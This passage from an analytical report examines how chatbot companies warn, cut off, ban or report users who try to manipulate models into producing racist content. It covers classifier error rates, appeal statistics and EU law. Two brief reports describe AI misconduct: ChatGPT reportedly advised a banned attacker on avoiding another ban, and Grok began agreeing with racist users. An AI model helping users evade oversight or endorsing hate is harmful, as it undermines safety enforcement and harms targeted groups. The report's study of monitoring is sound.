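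| Response | What the user loses | What a mistake costs a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | One answer | A minute spent rephrasing |
| Warn | Nothing yet | Worry, and perhaps avoidance of the subject |
| End the conversation | The thread and its context | Starting again |
| Restrict or suspend the account | Access for a time | Interrupted work |
| Close the account | Access, possibly for good | A paid tool and perhaps saved work |
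| Report the user to the police | Privacy, possibly liberty | An investigation |

Mistakes do much more harm as the measures become more severe, so one threshold can't suit them all. A company can block replies on fairly weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before it closes an account. It can set a higher threshold for the severe measures, wait for several flags, or have a trained reviewer read the conversation first. A reviewer is too slow to decide whether a reply should appear, but a decision about an account can usually wait.

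A detailed warning helps an innocent user understand what went wrong, but it also helps a manipulator work out which wording to change. Redwood Research's scheme for preventing biological weapons misuse removes anyone the reviewers catch without warning, which makes sense when a second chance could contribute to a weapon. A second chance with racist content risks another hateful speech, so a warning is easier to justify.

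### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. The policy prohibits promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination. It also prohibits bypassing Claude's safeguards without permission, for example by jailbreaking. A user who tries to trick Claude into writing a racist speech therefore breaks a rule even if the trick fails.

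The policy also states that a block does not by itself mean that the user has violated anything. Real-time safeguards stop many harmless requests, so a company that counted every block as an offence would punish users for its classifier's mistakes. Anthropic lets some professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so neither would help a historian whose work on propaganda keeps triggering a hate classifier.

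According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to businesses that build products on Claude depend on the level of violating behaviour across the whole account. A few manipulative customers could therefore cause a business to receive a warning even if it has done nothing wrong itself, which gives businesses a reason to run their own checks.

On its help page about account actions, OpenAI describes a similar series of steps, which includes warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closure. Users who try to bypass a safeguard can receive a warning, and continued violations can lead to closure. Discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. An older OpenAI help page includes hate and harassment among the reasons for deactivating an account.

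Most flags seem to lead to something milder than a ban. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances, for egregious behaviour. It may also stop a user from sharing the chat, which limits how far the content spreads without closing the account.

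OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) focuses on violence and gives more detail about what happens after activity is flagged. The automated systems that flag activity include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they decide the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts as well and try to detect new ones.

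Other companies' practice is known mainly from outside tests. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, Meta AI locked accounts for 24 hours, but the locks usually came too early to be evidence of a violation. In GAO's test, one company locked an account, but not in time to prevent the harm.

### Two reasons to end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents the feature mainly as part of the company's research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems might have interests that people could harm. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it considered the feature a precaution that took little effort.

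The decision drew on tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations that let it do so. Anthropic gives the examples of requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that could enable terrorism, but does not report results for racist requests.

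Anthropic directs Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. When a journalist tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the model kept chatting.

Ending a conversation does little to stop a user who is trying to manipulate the model. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there. Someone whose role-play failed at the tenth message could go back to the ninth and try another wording. This design is reasonable because the feature exists to get the model out of an abusive exchange, though it would be a serious flaw if the feature were meant as a penalty.

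Anthropic has since widened the protection. Claude's Constitution, published in January 2026, notes that Claude can also end conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The current Usage Policy prohibits sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, so abusing Claude can now break the rules even if the user doesn't ask for anything harmful.

OpenAI announced its own version on 30 October 2026 to help prevent violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes the same sequence. Unlike Claude's feature, OpenAI's can lead from ended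 chats to a paused account.

The two companies' instructions partly conflict. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, while OpenAI's feature acts on signs of possible harm to others. The policies do not conflict in every case, because a person can be fixated on violence without being about to attack. But they rest on different guesses about whether a dangerous person is safer with the chatbot or without it, and neither company has published evidence that would settle the question.

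In the same announcement, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This means OpenAI does not have to infer whether a user is a historian or an admirer of the attacker, but a historian studying a racist massacre will get the same restricted answer as the admirer.

### When manipulation attempts are rare

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 1,000 of them are manipulation attempts, and the monitor's recall is 90%. It catches 900 attempts and misses 100. The number of innocent users it catches depends on the false positive rate, the share of the 999,000 harmless conversations that it flags.

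| False positive rate | Attempts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 900/5,895 = 15% |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 900/1,400 = 64% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 17 of every 20 flags would be mistakes. At 0.05%, more than a third still would be. The rate in the second row is plausible for weapons, since Anthropic's weapons monitor would have refused about 0.05% of exchanges in total. Such a low rate is harder to achieve for hate. To catch half of the hateful tweets in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the detectors would have had to flag about 3% of the harmless ones.

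Account decisions depend on how the flags accumulate. Take a user who has 200 conversations in a year, all harmless, with a monitor whose false positive rate is 0.05%. If the mistakes are independent, then

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

chance of two or more = 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.0005 × 0.9995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.5%

A company that closed accounts at the first flag would remove almost one in ten of its regular, innocent users. If it warned them at the first flag and closed the account at the second, it would remove about one in 200. A real manipulator who made three attempts would still have a 97% chance of being flagged at least twice, assuming 90% recall and independent detections. On these assumptions, the proposal to warn users first and remove them later is a good one.

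The weak point is that a monitor's mistakes about one person are often not independent, because the cause of one mistake often recurs in that person's work. A historian who pastes in segregation-era speeches, a moderator who asks about coded insults and a victim documenting months of abuse will repeatedly send text that confuses a classifier, as will speakers of a dialect it misjudges.

Suppose 100,000 innocent users have 200 conversations each, and 1,000 of these users work on racism in some way. The monitor wrongly flags 2% of the conversations of those 1,000 users and about 0.03% of everyone else's, which keeps the overall average at 0.05%.

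| Innocent users | Number | False positive rate | With two or more false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on racism | 1,000 | 2% | 911 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 0.03% | 174 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.05% | 1,085 |

If every user had the average false positive rate, about 470 innocent users would get two or more false flags. In this example, more than twice as many do, and 84% of them are among the 1% of users who work on racism. The two-flag rule would remove nine in ten of the users who work on racism, many of whom are trying to understand or oppose it. A test that reported only the average false positive rate would not show this.

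A company can reduce the damage by comparing a user's number of flags with their number of conversations. The typical researcher in this example has four flags in 200 conversations, whereas a persistent manipulator might have 20 in 25. The company could also treat several flags with the same cause as one piece of evidence, since ten quotations from the same archive do not make a user ten times as suspicious. For computer use and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic already summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together for patterns across an account. A similar summary could show a reviewer that every flagged message quoted a text and asked about its history.

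### Trials of warnings on social media

The best-known experiments on whether warnings change users' behaviour took place on Twitter. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues studied about 4,300 users who had recently posted hateful language and who followed someone Twitter had just suspended. The experiment began in July 2020, when abuse of Black and Asian people was common on the site. The researchers randomly assigned users to a control group or one of six groups that received different warnings.

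The warnings were public tweets from accounts the researchers had set up. Each pointed out that Twitter had suspended an account the user followed, probably for hateful language, and that the user could be next. Over the following week, the share of the warned users' tweets that contained hateful language fell by up to 10%. The most politely worded warnings reduced it by 15% to 20%. The effects had faded a month later.

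These are relative reductions. If 5% of a user's tweets had been hateful, a 10% reduction would bring the share to 4.5%. The researchers measured hateful language with a word list, so some users may have expressed the same hatred in words that weren't on it. But the warnings came from strangers with no power over the account, so a notice from Twitter might have had more effect.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested a gentler approach. Randomly chosen users saw a prompt to reconsider when Twitter's software classified their draft tweet as offensive. The prompt contained no threat, and users could post anyway. Users who were eligible for prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. After seeing a prompt, people cancelled the tweet 9% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and posted it unchanged 69% of the time. They also wrote fewer offensive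 tweets later. The experiment covered offensive language in general, not only hatred of a group.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West analysed 412 million Facebook comments to study the effects of deleting or hiding them. Without random assignment, they compared comments that scored just above the threshold for action with comments that scored just below it. Such comments are nearly alike, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the action. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. Hiding a comment had only small effects that could have been due to chance. The rules covered many kinds of content besides hate.

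These studies make it plausible that a response the user notices can reduce abuse a little. There seems to be no published randomised trial of warnings to chatbot users, and the settings differ so much that the figures may not carry over. Someone warned in public on Twitter may worry about their reputation or about losing followers, whereas a chatbot conversation is private. Many people who post abuse on Twitter are also reacting in anger and may need only a pause. Someone who has spent an hour on a role-play has already thought about it, and may only learn from a warning that they need to disguise the next attempt differently.

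Warnings could work better in a chatbot on users who are only curious. People who try a jailbreak they saw online may not know that it breaks the rules, and they have little reason to continue once they find out. Warnings could prevent a large share of manipulation attempts if most come from such people, but perhaps only 10% if most come from a few persistent users.

A company could cheaply test whether warnings reduce repeat attempts. It would randomly assign flagged users to see either a blocked reply alone or a blocked reply with a warning, then count how many in each group tried again within three months. If 30% of the unwarned group tried again, the trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27% in the warned group. The company should also record how often each group had harmless conversations about race afterwards, because a warning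 might frighten people away from the subject, and a count of violations would not show this.

Such a trial is already possible. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. They address a very different harm, but a controlled test of them would show whether an interruption during a private conversation changes what people do next.

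### Coming back after a ban

A ban only works if the user cannot easily return. Anthropic prohibits banned users from coming back through a new account or someone else's, and OpenAI tries to detect new accounts that banned users open, but a new email address takes minutes to create. Requiring proof of identity would make returning harder, but every innocent user would also have to hand over documents, and some of the people who most need a private place to ask about racism might stay away.

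The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how little a ban can do against a determined person. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) recounts the events in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and then died by suicide. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) covers an investigation that found ChatGPT had reportedly given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

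That case involved mass violence, and a single case can't show how often banned users return. But it does show that a chatbot that refuses harmful requests may still answer a seemingly ordinary question about its own company's enforcement, a gap that is easy to overlook. A banned user who wants racist text has an even simpler option, which is to run an open-weight model at home.

A ban can still be worthwhile because it interrupts people who produce abuse in bulk, who have to rebuild their accounts each time, and stops casual offenders who won't bother to open another account.

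### Reviewers, police and users at risk

Human review makes removal fairer, but it also means that strangers read private conversations. People ask chatbots about abuse they have suffered, and about prejudices they are ashamed of and want to examine. Some will avoid these conversations if they expect a reviewer to read them. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. These measures limit who reads a conversation, but users still don't know whether anyone has read theirs.

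Reporting a user to the police goes much further. OpenAI did this over 200 times between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026. The periods differ and one request may cover several people, but OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about as readily as they contact it.

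OpenAI says that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not said how many led to an arrest or a charge. It cites, for example, the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that the company handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, the objection is sound in general, for the same reason that an exchange classifier reads both sides of a conversation.

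정 describes how companies face legal risk both when they report users to the police and when they don't. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attack, partly because it saw warning signs and did not report them. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. A company that reports too readily may breach its users' privacy. A company that screens conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that never looked. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

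OpenAI's stated standard for contacting the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Racist requests, such as one for a bigoted speech about the Velmari, usually do not meet it, but a message naming a Velmari family and the time they leave for school might. Companies should therefore report only threats to the police, and a company that reported offensive opinions would be acting as a censor for the state.

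Another drawback of removing users is that the company loses contact with them. A chatbot can answer a racist claim with evidence or encourage someone who is planning violence to seek help, but only while the conversation continues. Anthropic's instruction to Claude not to end conversations with people at imminent risk reflects this concern. OpenAI partly addresses it by notifying parents with linked accounts when a teenager has broken its rules on violence, a practice that began in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

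This objection is stronger if the chatbot was arguing with the user. If it had started to agree, as Grok did in July 2025, the user is probably better off once the conversation ends. A company can also limit the harm while keeping some contact, for example by suspending an account for a day or letting the user continue with a version that will discuss racism but not write speeches.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

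Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of its bans, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and that page's January 2026 and July 2026 editions. No AI Lockout, a campaign against unfair account closures, repeats Anthropic's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
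| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic does not break the totals down by cause. They include bans on accounts from countries where it does not offer Claude and bans for violating its terms of service, so they do not show how many people it banned for racist content or for manipulation.

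These figures also give little indication of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals are about 0.4% of all bans in that period, which is roughly the smallest plausible error rate. If the users who did not appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That figure is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead. This leaves a very wide range, which Anthropic could narrow by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, including uncontested ones.

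OpenAI provides less information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company's October announcement did not include the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

An appeal is only useful if the user knows what to contest. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Kazakhstan complains that OpenAI closed an account in March 2026 without naming any violation and rejected the appeal within a day. This is a single, unverified complaint. According to OpenAI's current help page, closure notices give the reason, and users can request a review of warnings, suspensions and closures. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete their account and in most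 cases export their data, so a researcher who is wrongly banned need not lose their work.

A useful notice to someone wrongly banned over racist content would quote the flagged passage and name the rule. A historian, for example, could then point out that the passage came from a 1950s pamphlet. The notice might also help someone trying to evade the safeguards, but much less than a real-time warning would, because they can't test new wording on a closed account.

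### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content. Platforms must warn these users first and suspend them for a reasonable period. The article does not require platforms to remove them permanently.

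A platform has to judge each case individually and consider all the relevant facts, including how many illegal items the user posted, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were, and the user's intention where the platform can identify it. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.

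Article 23 probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, and a private chat is not shared with the public. Features that make chats or custom chatbots public may meet the definition. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but does not discuss Article 23. X is clearly an online platform, so Article 23 applies to a user who keeps posting illegal hate speech there, whether or not Grok wrote the posts.

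The article also covers less than a chatbot company's own rules, because much racist speech is legal and a failed manipulation attempt may produce no content. A company could still apply the same test voluntarily. Because the test considers proportion as well as number, it would help the historian with four flagged conversations out of 200, whose account a simple two-flag rule would close.
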